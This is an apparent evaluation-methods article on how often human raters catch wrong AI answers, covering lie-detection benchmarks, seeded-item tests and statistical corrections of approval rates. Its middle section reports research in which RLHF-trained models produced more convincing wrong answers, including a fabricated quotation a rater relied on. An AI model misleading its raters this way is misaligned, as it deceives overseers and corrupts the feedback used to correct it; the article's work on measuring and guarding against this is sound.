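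An evaluator who doesn't know how a model's tone relates to its accuracy can start with the second row, which keeps the lie-detection d′ of 0.24. A higher value is justified only with evidence that the model sounds less confident when it is wrong. A lower value is safer if the developer trained the model on ratings that rewarded an assured style, because its most confident answers may be no more accurate than the rest.

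## Checking the figure against raters who judged AI answers

The estimates so far start from how well people detect lies and then adjust for how AI answers differ. A more direct test is to show people AI answers and compare their verdicts with a trusted answer key. The experiment by Wen and colleagues comes closest to ordinary rating work, and a later critique addresses how far its results generalize.

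### Raters of reading answers and computer programs

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. They cut each question down to two options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. A model chose one and wrote an argument for it. The answer key came from three to five people who had worked without a time limit.

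The raters were 35 native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students. They saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was correct. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

For the programming task, ten college students who knew Python judged programs written for APPS, a collection of difficult coding problems. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own test cases. The collection's own test suite, which averages 34 tests per problem, determined whether each program was correct.

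Wen and colleagues first hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, gave each of them a trial of ten items, and dropped people who were careless, cheated or agreed blindly with the model. The remaining raters were probably better than an unscreened group would have been.

Each group judged a small model's output from before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions and once with the general reward model built from Chatbot Arena preferences. For programming, they automatically rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because programmers in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

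| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after RLHF | Mistaken verdicts on all answers, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The rates for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare the same questions. There were about 100 of these in each set-up, so each percentage could easily be off by several points. The 41.0% and 46.7% in the first two rows describe the same starting model, and the gap between them may be chance. The rises after training are much larger, and between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the set-up, made more errors on the trained model's output.

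The raters kept trying. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions of the model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The model's arguments had changed. Before training, it often argued for one option and ended up defending the other, which raters noticed. After training, it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with a made-up quotation full of economic statistics, and the rater cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

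The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the programmers had to rely on their own tests. One rater judged a program fully correct after it passed all four of the rater's tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests in the collection.

The programmers tended to make the same mistakes. Their verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the full test suite. A second programmer who writes similar simple tests will often approve the same faulty program.

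### Faults in the training

In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the experiment's code and found faults that they think undermine its main conclusion.

In the reading task, the model usually couldn't have found the correct answer because the training code cut each passage to roughly 480 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the complete and shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original training, the model learned to choose the same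 letter about 98% of the time and optimized the argument instead.

The researchers then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

Most of that gain came from the fuller passage, because accuracy stayed near chance when they kept the newer model but cut the passage again. Even with the cuts, though, the newer model's accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore depended partly on the older model or on other details of the set-up.

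Chandna and colleagues didn't try the repair with the other reward model or retrain the programming model, although they found a milder version of the same fault there. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense programs that raters found hard to follow.

The original authors replied that the limits were deliberate. They argued that human raters can't check a long article in a few minutes, so a reward model that isn't given the passage imitates realistic supervision. They added that many developers lack the computing power to train on long texts and have to shorten them. They stand by their description of the misleading behaviour as unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

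Their reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the shortened passages. A developer might well have to rely on hurried raters, but would have little reason to train a model on questions it can't answer. Chandna and colleagues also point out that the original paper didn't mention either limit.

Despite the critique, the raters' verdicts can still be used to estimate a catch rate. These 35 raters had the complete passage in front of them and still accepted 65% to 70% of the trained models' wrong answers. The critique does raise doubt about whether ordinary RLHF would produce equally misleading answers, so an evaluator shouldn't assume from this evidence that each round of training adds 24 percentage points to the share of wrong answers that raters accept.

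When Wen and colleagues trained models on the correct answer key rather than the original reward, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose much less. This also suggests that the original reward caused the larger increase.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so we don't know how well raters would have caught the repaired model's errors, though it would certainly have made fewer. If raters still accepted 70% of wrong answers, they would let through about 20 wrong answers in every 100 from a model that is right 72% of the time, compared with 35 from one that is right half the time. The remaining errors might be easier or harder to catch. A model that has read the passage may invent less evidence than one that is mostly guessing, but its mistakes may also be subtler.

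### How much skill these raters had

Wen and colleagues reported the rate at which raters accepted wrong answers but not the rate at which they accepted right ones, and calculating d′ requires both. We can estimate the second rate from the raters' overall error rate and the model's accuracy.

Before training with the general reward, about 52% of the reading model's answers were right and 48% were wrong. Raters accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers, which makes 22.4 mistakes per 100 answers. They made 40.8 mistakes per 100 in total, so the other 18.4 must be right answers that they rejected. That is about 35% of the 52 right answers, so they accepted the other 65%. The formula from the first section gives a d′ of about 0.46.

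The same calculation gives a d′ of about 0.1 after training. These figures are rough because the pass rate on wrong answers covers only some of the questions, while the share of mistaken verdicts covers all of them. This mismatch causes only a small error in d′ when right and wrong answers are about equally common.

For the other reward model, d′ falls from about 0.36 to about −0.4, assuming half the answers were right both before and after training. A negative d′ means raters accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The exact value depends on the model's accuracy, but it is negative if at least about 22% of the answers were right. A model that guesses between two options gets 50% right.

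The programmers did considerably better. Chandna and colleagues measured 35% accuracy for the starting model. If accuracy stayed close to that level, the programmers' d′ fell from about 0.9 to about 0.3.

The readers had three minutes with a 4,000-word source that takes about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary speed, so they could consult only part of it and had to judge largely from the argument. That probably explains why their d′ on the starting model was only slightly above the lie-detection figure of 0.24. The programmers could run the code, and even a few simple tests exposed many of the starting model's errors.

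### People who received AI advice

In other experiments, people answered questions themselves and could see an AI system's answers. Someone who submits the AI's answer has in effect approved it, so these experiments also measure how often people accept wrong answers. But the participants were not working as raters, and nobody had asked them to look for errors.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven test questions of a type that has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. In the first experiment, 238 people could consult GPT-4o on every question. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some questions and the tempting one on others, each with a short explanation.

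People consulted the AI about half the time. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, which gives a catch rate of 20% and a d′ of 0.62.

The catch rate is less than half the 48% for lie-detection judges, even though the d′ is more than twice as high, because Shaw and Nave's participants were much more willing to accept an answer. A lie-detection judge who accepted 92.7% of truths would catch only 11% of lies. If the participants had accepted only 61% of right answers, the rate at which lie-detection judges accepted truths, they would have caught about 63% of the wrong ones with the same skill.

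The experiment also shows that people don't use all the knowledge they have. A separate group of 121 people without AI got 45.8% of the questions right. People who could consult the AI got only 31.5% right on questions where it would give the wrong answer. Access to the AI was assigned at random, so the two groups should have been about equally able. Nearly a third of the people who could have worked out the answer alone therefore got it wrong when wrong advice was available.

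People with higher scores on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice, and people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it.

In a second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question:

| Time allowed | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 |
| 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 |

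The time limit made people follow right advice less often but hardly changed how often they followed wrong advice. The difference between the two effects could be chance (p = 0.10), and counting timeouts as incorrect answers may have contributed to it. The negative d′ is therefore weak evidence that hurried people prefer wrong answers. Another reason for caution is that people without a time limit scored 0.62 in the first experiment and 0.19 in the second, although the task was nearly the same. The first experiment took place in a laboratory, while most participants in the second were online.

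In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested a harsher case, in which the AI was almost always wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer.

The researchers chose these details because online text rarely mentions them, so language models tend to invent an answer. Step 3.5 Flash, the model whose answers participants saw, nearly always did. Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were often right on five of the questions but failed on the hardest. The results therefore show what people do with wrong AI advice, not how often AI advice is wrong.

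In the experiments that did not pay people for accuracy, participants got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence in one of these experiments, and it averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

Their last experiment most resembles rating, because the AI's answer appeared automatically:

| Condition | Correct | Declined to answer | Answered wrongly |
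|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| Wrong AI answer shown | 7% | 1% | 92% |
| Wrong AI answer shown, with pay for accuracy | 14% | 7% | 79% |

Anyone who answered correctly or declined to answer had rejected the AI's answer, so the catch rate was at least 8% without the payment and 21% with it. The true rates may be higher, because some people could have rejected the AI's answer and then given a wrong answer of their own. The payment added 10 cents for a correct answer and deducted 10 cents for a wrong one. It made no difference to accuracy among people who saw no AI answer, so it seems to have made people more willing to use what they already knew or to admit that they didn't know.

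We can't calculate a d′ for these participants because they never saw a set of right AI answers. People who grow more suspicious may also reject more right answers, as they did in the lie-detection experiments, but this design couldn't show whether that happened here.

### Expertise and difficult questions

The earlier estimates suggested that a rater's catch rate depends mainly on the share of errors the rater can check. For difficult science questions, that share can be estimated from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in 2024. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the subject got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions they later recognised as flawed. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, compared with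 25% for guessing, despite having unrestricted web access and spending over half an hour per question on average.

These people answered the questions themselves rather than judging AI answers, so their scores show only what they knew or could find out. If each person either knew the answer or guessed at random among the four options, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%.

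Suppose raters could check the same shares of a model's errors and caught 15% of the rest from impressions, the same share of lies that a lie-detection judge catches when accepting 90% of truths. The outsiders would then catch about 25% of the errors and the experts about 60%. An unaided outsider, without the web, would probably catch fewer.

Both estimates could be wrong in either direction. Checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding one, so raters might recognise more errors than they could have corrected. But Shaw and Nave's results suggest that people often accept wrong answers they could have checked. The questions a strong model gets wrong may also be the ones experts find hardest. GPT-4 got 39% on GPQA's hardest subset when GPQA appeared, and later models are much better, so raters now probably have to catch different errors from the ones GPT-4 made.

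In *Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions*, participants said how confident they were of solving a problem on their own before rating a model's attempt. Some of those with low confidence rated a wrong solution as completely correct. The researchers describe these as individual cases, so they don't show how often raters make this mistake.

People can't be relied on to catch errors on easy questions either. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared several families of models and found that questions that are easy for people are usually easier for models too. But they found no level of difficulty low enough that either the models made no errors or people reliably spotted them. Schellaert concludes in AlphaGalileo's press release about the paper, *Large artificial intelligence language models,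 increasingly unreliable*, that relying on users to check answers is not the solution, because people trust models too much and miss errors at different levels of difficulty.

Those models are old, and current ones make far fewer simple mistakes. The result is still a reason not to assume that raters tested on easy questions will miss only a negligible number of errors.

### The results on one scale

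The table below compares the experiments with the lie-detection average. It also includes two experiments from the previous section, by Steyvers and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues. The rates for Kim and colleagues are calculated from their participants' agreement and accuracy.

| Experiment | Judges | Time and sources | Right answers accepted | Catch rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie detection, Bond and DePaulo | Mostly students | Immediate verdict, no sources | 61% | 48% | 0.24 |
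| Steyvers and colleagues | Online participants | No sources | – | – | 0.32 to 0.37 |
| Wen and colleagues, reading, before RLHF | Screened freelancers | 3 minutes, passage | about 55% to 65% | 53% to 59% | about 0.4 to 0.5 |
| The same, after RLHF | The same | The same | about 48% to 74% | 30% to 35% | about −0.4 to 0.1 |
| Wen and colleagues, programs, before RLHF | Screened programming students | 10 minutes, could run code | about 65% | 70% | about 0.9 |
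| The same, after RLHF | The same | The same | about 60% | 52% | about 0.3 |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | Laboratory participants | No time limit | 93% | 20% | 0.62 |
| Shaw and Nave, second experiment | Mostly online participants | No time limit | 80% | 25% | 0.19 |
| The same, under time pressure | The same | 30 seconds | 67% | 28% | −0.14 |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, last experiment | Online participants | AI answer shown, no pay for accuracy | – | at least 8% | – |
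| Kim and colleagues, answers without hedges | Members of the public | Could search the web | 95% | about 33% | about 1.2 |

The catch rates range from about 8% to 70%, which includes the lie-detection figure of 48%, but some groups were stricter than others. Kim's participants caught a smaller share of wrong answers than the lie-detection judges did of lies, but their d′ was five times as high.

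Most people who had some way to check the answers had a higher d′ than lie-detection judges. The programmers could run tests, and Kim's participants could look things up. Shaw and Nave's questions needed no outside facts, so a careful person could work out the answers. This fits the argument that lie-detection figures underestimate how well raters catch errors they can check. The readers had the right source but too little time to use it, and gained much less.

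Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues could judge only from the answer and explanation, and they performed close to the lie-detection figure. Their d′ was higher, but for a rater who accepts 90% of right answers, the difference would raise the catch rate by at most about three percentage points.

The results below 0.24 have different causes. The flawed training made the wrong answers to the reading questions persuasive for reasons unrelated to the passage. Shaw and Nave deliberately used the errors that people find most tempting, which may explain why their second group scored no higher than lie-detection judges even with unlimited time.

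These results support planning with a range rather than a single corrected figure. For raters who accept 90% of right answers, the lie-detection d′ gives a catch rate of 15%. At the same acceptance rate, the experiments with the reading model suggest about 21% before training and, in the worst set-up, about 4% after it. Programmers as skilled as those who judged the starting model's code would catch about 35%.

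The range is least reliable for specialists judging current models. None of the raters in the table had advanced expertise in the subject of the answers, and most of the models are several generations old. If the GPQA scores indicate how many errors a specialist can check, a chemist rating chemistry answers could do far better than any of these groups. But the errors that remain in a strong model's chemistry answers may be ones that chemists also miss. Only a test of chemists on that model's answers would show which effect is larger.

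## Measuring one's own raters and reading their approval rate

To run such a test, an evaluator mixes *seeded items*, answers already known to be right or wrong, into the raters' ordinary work and counts how many of the right ones and how many of the wrong ones the raters accept. Airport X-ray machines similarly project images of weapons into scans of passengers' bags. The counts give the two pass rates and d′ for these raters on these answers, so the evaluator doesn't have to borrow them from lie detection. The evaluator can also use the pass rates to estimate the share of answers that are right from an approval rate, but with unskilled raters the estimate is too uncertain to use.

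### Collecting answers with a trusted key

The best seeded items come from the model whose answers the raters normally judge. The evaluator gives that model questions with a trusted answer key and keeps some of its right and wrong answers. The key can be a test suite for code or a published solution for exam questions. For open questions, experts have to check each answer.

If a strong model makes too few mistakes on questions with an answer key to test the raters, the evaluator can use a collection of known errors instead. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five such collections, covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Each contains questions with long solutions, which experts have either confirmed or marked at the point where the reasoning goes wrong. The questions need specialist knowledge, and the errors are serious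 enough to make the final answer wrong.

For some of the five sets, the researchers searched for difficult cases. For others, they had a model write an error into a solution, and experts reviewed the result and sometimes rewrote it. Neither method gives a random sample of the mistakes a current model makes, so the catch rate on these items may be higher or lower than in live work.

Recchia and colleagues point out that most research on supervising AI has tested whether judges reach the right verdict, and much less has tested whether they find the actual flaw. A rater who rejects 40% of answers at random will reject 40% of the wrong ones. If raters have to briefly explain what is wrong, the evaluator can compare their reasons with the experts' notes. Having to explain makes rejecting an answer more work than accepting it, which may make raters more lenient, so the evaluator should ask for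 reasons in the live work too.

Answer keys also contain mistakes. Suppose a rater accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, but one in ten of the answers the key marks wrong is actually right. The rater will then appear to accept 45% of wrong answers. If the most knowledgeable raters all disagree with the key about an answer, an expert should check it again.

### Making the wrong answers as polished as the right ones

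If the wrong answers are shorter, clumsier or less confident than the right ones, raters can sort them by style, and the test will overstate their skill at catching errors. The simplest safeguard is to generate both kinds with the same model and the same instructions about length and format. An evaluator who has to add an error to a right answer should also revise the rest of the answer to agree with it, because a contradiction would reveal the error.

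The evaluator can check the set by trying to separate right answers from wrong ones with a simple statistical model that uses only features such as length, formatting and the number of hedges. The model should do no better than guessing. If it picks the right answer in 65% of pairs, raters could reach a d′ of about 0.54 from style alone, more than twice the lie-detection figure.

When the evaluator doesn't know what the model's real mistakes look like, it is safer to make the seeded errors as polished as the correct answers. But if the model sounds less sure when it is wrong, the seeded errors should too, since raters can use that cue in their ordinary work.

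The seeded errors should also match the real ones in type. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looked for two types of target and missed more of whichever type was rarer, even though the total number of targets stayed the same. If most seeded errors are wrong dates, raters may get better at spotting wrong dates and worse at spotting faulty reasoning.

### Why the number of distinct answers matters

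Five hundred judgements could come from 500 raters who all judge one answer, or from one rater who judges 500. Levine, Daiku and Masip (2021) compared such designs in *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size*. They started with 19,348 verdicts from an experiment in which 50 people each answered eight questions, half of them falsely, and judged one another's replies. From these data they drew thousands of smaller, simulated experiments and measured how much average accuracy varied from one to the next:

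| Total judgements | Speakers | Judges | Standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 6.2 |
| 500 | 25 | 20 | 2.6 |
| 500 | 500 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 1.8 |

Doubling the number of judges hardly helped when there was only one speaker, because all the judges were reacting to the same person. As in earlier research, accuracy varied more between speakers (a standard deviation of 8 points) than between judges (3 points). Levine, Daiku and Masip recommend at least 500 judgements in total, and at least 20 speakers for 50 judges. They advise against having each judge give only one verdict.

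For AI answers, the evaluator should count distinct answers rather than models. *Disentangling Person and Message Effects on Variation in Lie-Detection Judgments* analysed more than 45,000 judgements, with several messages from each speaker. Differences between messages explained 21% of the variation in accuracy, and who the speaker was explained nothing further. Most of that 21% came from whether the message was true or false, which a test of raters measures separately.

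Wrong AI answers may vary more than lies do in how easy they are to catch, since raters might catch a blunder almost every time but a subtle error almost never. Suppose raters catch 60% of wrong answers on average, and the catch rate for individual answers has a standard deviation of 25 points. The table shows the margin of error (half the width of a 95% interval) for 500 judgements of wrong answers, ignoring differences between raters.

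| Distinct wrong answers | Raters per answer | Margin of error for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 16 points |
| 50 | 10 | 8 points |
| 250 | 2 | 5 points |
| 500 | 1 | 4 points |

The number of raters still matters, because pass rates depend on raters' strictness as well as their skill. In the data that Levine, Daiku and Masip used, the share of messages that people judged true varied slightly more between judges (9 points) than between speakers (8 points). A test with two unusually strict raters would give a misleading catch rate, however many answers they judged.

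A reasonable first test might therefore use 100 wrong and 100 right answers, with five raters per answer. If 20 raters share the work, each judges 50 seeded items. No rater should see both a right and a wrong version of the same answer, because comparing them would reveal the error.

### How many wrong answers to mix in

People tend to miss what they're searching for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a tool among overlapping pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, but 30% when one in a hundred did.

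Extremely rare targets are even harder to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of forbidden items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Checking identity documents is closer to a rater's job, because the checker decides whether each document is genuine. In *You shall not pass*, when 80% of the cases were genuine or 80% were fake, people made more errors on the rarer kind.

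Rarity seems to affect how willing people are to report a problem more than how well they can detect one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when threats are rare, people searching baggage find a smaller share of them, raise fewer false alarms, and look at fewer objects in each bag. The equivalent for a rater would be to skim an answer and accept it.

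However, rarity can have the opposite effect on people who never learn whether their verdicts were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, asked people to judge whether coloured dots were blue. After 200 dots, the share from the blue half of the colour range fell from 50% to 10%. People who received feedback after every verdict became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue, as the prevalence effect predicts. Without feedback, they became more willing. d′ hardly changed in either group.

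Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback may notice that they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice their false alarms. The same two shifts appeared in a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes. But the shift without feedback did not appear in people who had just completed the condition with feedback, so earlier experience can carry over.

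Raters usually get no feedback, so they might become stricter as wrong answers become rarer. They might also become more lenient because they have learned to expect right answers. It is therefore safest to test them with about the same share of wrong answers as in their ordinary work.

The evaluator can do this by mixing the seeded items into the live answers a few at a time. Suppose 10% of live answers are wrong, half of the seeded items are wrong, and each rater judges 50 answers a day and has to judge 50 seeded items in total.

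| Seeded items as a share of all work | Wrong answers as a share of all work | Working days needed |
|---|---|---|
| One in four | 20% | 4 |
| One in twenty | 12% | 20 |

Researchers have used slow seeding in real medical work. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes inserting 50 positive and 50 negative cases into a hospital's ordinary breast-cancer screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers.

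If only 1% of live answers are wrong, seeding even one item in twenty would more than triple the share of wrong answers. The evaluator can then randomly assign raters to one of two seeding rates. If the catch rates differ by more than chance would explain, the one measured at the lower seeding rate is the better guide to live work.

The evaluator also has to decide whether to tell raters how they did on the seeded items. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites an earlier study that tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets. Only adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. Feedback therefore changes the behaviour the evaluator is trying to measure, so the evaluator needs to measure raters again after giving it.

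Raters who recognise seeded items may check them more carefully than live answers. They may be doing this if they spend longer on seeded items, or if they catch more seeded errors each week without rejecting more live answers.

### Calculating the pass rates and d′

The formulas in the first section turn the counts into pass rates and d′, but a small test leaves d′ very uncertain. With 100 independent judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, pass rates of 90% and 40% give a d′ of 1.5 with a margin of error of 0.4. Pass rates of 61% and 52% give a d′ of about 0.2 with a margin of 0.35, so a test this small couldn't show whether those raters had any skill.

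Several judgements of the same answer are not independent, and formulas that assume they are will give intervals that are too narrow. The *bootstrap* can allow for this. A computer draws a random sample of the seeded answers, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and keeps all the verdicts on each answer together. It recalculates the pass rates and d′, then repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

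*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied this method to reviews of 82 scientific papers. The researchers resampled whole papers 10,000 times so that the interval reflected differences between papers. An evaluator with only a few raters should resample the raters as well as the answers.

### Working back from the approval rate

Raters approve some right answers and some wrong ones, so:

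approval rate = (share right × pass rate on right answers) + (share wrong × pass rate on wrong answers)

The share wrong is 1 minus the share right. Substituting that and rearranging gives:

share right = (approval rate − pass rate on wrong answers) / (pass rate on right answers − pass rate on wrong answers)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI models that judge other models' answers, and the algebra is the same for people. For the imaginary rater in the first section, who approved 85% of the answers, it gives (85 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 90%, the true share of correct answers.

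Lee and colleagues show that the uncorrected approval rate equals the share of answers that are right at only one point, where raters wrongly accept as many answers as they wrongly reject. If raters approve 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, this happens when 80% of the answers are right. The approval rate overstates the model's accuracy below that point and understates it above.

The correction works badly when the two pass rates are close. The next table compares that rater with one who has the average pass rates from lie detection, to one decimal place. The last two rows assume that 70% of the answers are right and that the evaluator knows the pass rates exactly.

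| | Pass rates of 61.3% and 52.5% | Pass rates of 90% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate if 70% of answers are right | 58.66% | 75% |
| Approval rate if 90% are right | 60.42% | 85% |
| Approval rate if 70% are right, but the pass rate on wrong answers is 10 points higher | 61.66% | 78% |
| Margin of error for the share right, from 1,000 independent judgements | about 35 points | about 5 points |
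| Judgements needed for a margin of 5 points | about 48,000 | about 1,150 |

For the less skilled raters, raising correctness from 70% to 90% increases the approval rate by only 1.8 points. If correctness stays at 70% but wrong answers become convincing enough that raters accept 10 points more of them, the approval rate rises by 3 points. An evaluator who looked only at approval would think the second change was the larger improvement, although correctness didn't change. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 20 points.

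The formula doesn't solve this problem if the evaluator keeps using the old pass rates. For the less skilled raters, it would estimate that 104% of the answers are correct, which at least shows something is wrong. For the more skilled raters, it would estimate 76% instead of the true 70%, which looks like an ordinary small improvement.

The margin of about 35 points is wide because the formula divides any error in the approval rate by the difference between the pass rates, which is only 0.088. Checking about seven randomly chosen answers against a trusted key would give a similarly precise estimate. For the more skilled raters, 1,000 judgements give about the same precision as 280 checked answers.

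### Allowing for uncertainty in the pass rates

The pass rates themselves are estimates, so the real margins are wider than those in the table. The approximate formula that Lee and colleagues use, before small-sample adjustments, is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √[A(1 − A)/n + S² × R(1 − R)/r + (1 − S)² × W(1 − W)/w] / (R − W)

A is the approval rate and n is the number of live judgements behind it. S is the estimated share of live answers that are right. R and W are the pass rates on right and wrong answers, based on r and w seeded judgements. For the more skilled raters, with 70% of live answers right, using 100 seeded judgements of each kind increases the margin from about 5 points to 11. With 400 of each, the margin is about 7 points.

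An evaluator who wants only the catch rate needs to seed only wrong answers. Correcting an approval rate also requires right answers, which can matter more because an error in their pass rate affects most of the live work. The formula implies that about 59% of the seeded judgements should be of right answers if 70% of live answers are right, and about 85% if 90% are right. A larger share of right answers also keeps the seeded items closer to the ordinary mix. Lee and colleagues suggest choosing the split from the results of a small pilot, such as ten items of each kind.

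### Checking seeded errors against live ones

Seeded errors may be easier to catch than live ones, especially if someone has written them into answers that were originally right. Suppose raters accept 90% of right answers, 40% of seeded errors and 55% of live errors. If 70% of live answers are right, the approval rate will be 79.5%, and the formula will give 79% as the share of live answers that are right.

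An expert can look for this problem by checking a random sample of the live answers that raters approved. If seeded and live errors were equally easy to catch, about 11% of the approved answers in this example would be wrong, but the real figure is 21%. A sample of 100 would usually be enough to raise suspicion, although a smaller discrepancy would take a larger sample to detect. If the two figures disagree, the evaluator should trust the sample of live answers and choose harder seeded errors.

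### Measuring again when the model or the raters change

Pass rates describe how particular raters judge a particular model's answers. Using them to correct another model's results can be worse than making no correction, as Fiedler (2026) found with AI judges in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. In one test on biology questions, the judge's pass rates for right and wrong answers were 38 percentage points apart for one small model, Qwen 2.5, but only 9 points apart for another, Gemma 3.

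| Estimate | Gemma's accuracy compared with Qwen's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 points higher | – |
| Uncorrected approval rates | 12.7 points lower | 7.9 to 17.3 points lower |
| Correction with the same pass rates for both models | 33 points lower | 19 to 49 points lower |
| Correction with separate pass rates | 0.2 points lower | 64 points lower to 53 points higher |

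The shared correction gave a wrong answer that appeared certain. Using separate pass rates produced an interval that reflected the uncertainty but was too wide to be useful. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference between the models in the gap between the judge's two pass rates, yet the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind when the models were almost equally accurate. Failing to find a difference between models is therefore not enough to justify using the same pass rates for both.

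Human raters may be more or less consistent across models than this AI judge was, but the same arithmetic applies to them. The evaluator should repeat the test with new seeded items from each new version of the model, and also after changing the raters, their instructions, their pay or their time limit. It helps to keep some old seeded items for raters who haven't seen them. If raters still catch the old errors but miss more of the new ones, the model's errors have probably become harder to catch. If they miss more of both, the raters have probably changed.

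When the pass rates are close together, a different estimate works better. The evaluator has experts check a random sample of the new model's live answers, and then makes a limited adjustment for the raters' verdicts:

share right = share right in the checked sample + weight × (approval rate on all the other answers − approval rate on the checked sample)

If raters approve more of the other answers than of those the experts checked, the checked sample was probably a little worse than average, and the formula adjusts the estimate upwards. The weight given to this difference in approval depends on the raters' skill. By Fiedler's formula, if 70% of answers are right, the weight is about 0.56 when raters pass 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, but only 0.08 when they pass 61.3% and 52.5%. With unskilled raters, the estimate depends almost entirely on the experts' sample. In the biology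 test, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 4.8.

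## Deciding which aids raters need

If a test with seeded items shows that raters miss too many wrong answers, the evaluator can tell them to be stricter or give them an aid. Stricter raters also reject more right answers, so an aid is worth adding only if it raises d′, the raters' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A study that reports only how many lies or errors people caught can't show whether an aid raised d′.

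### Training and single-cue rules

*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) pooled 30 studies that compared trained judges with untrained ones. Training raised overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. In the 11 studies that scored lies and truths separately, accuracy rose by 0.42 standard deviations on lies and 0.06 on truths, and the gain on truths could be due to chance.

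These judges typically assessed about 20 statements each, so the overall gain is roughly four percentage points, from 54% to 58%. d′ rises from 0.24 to a little over 0.4 by the same rough conversion. A trained rater who accepts 90% of right answers would catch about 20% of wrong ones instead of 15%. Judges became more suspicious, but they also got better at telling lies from truths, since suspicion alone would have lowered their accuracy on truths.

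Training judges on what people say had an effect size of 0.65, about twice the average, while telling them whether their verdicts were right had a small effect (0.19). Courses of 20 minutes or less had no effect. The effect of training was smaller in unpublished studies (0.20) than in published ones (0.37), so the average may be too high.

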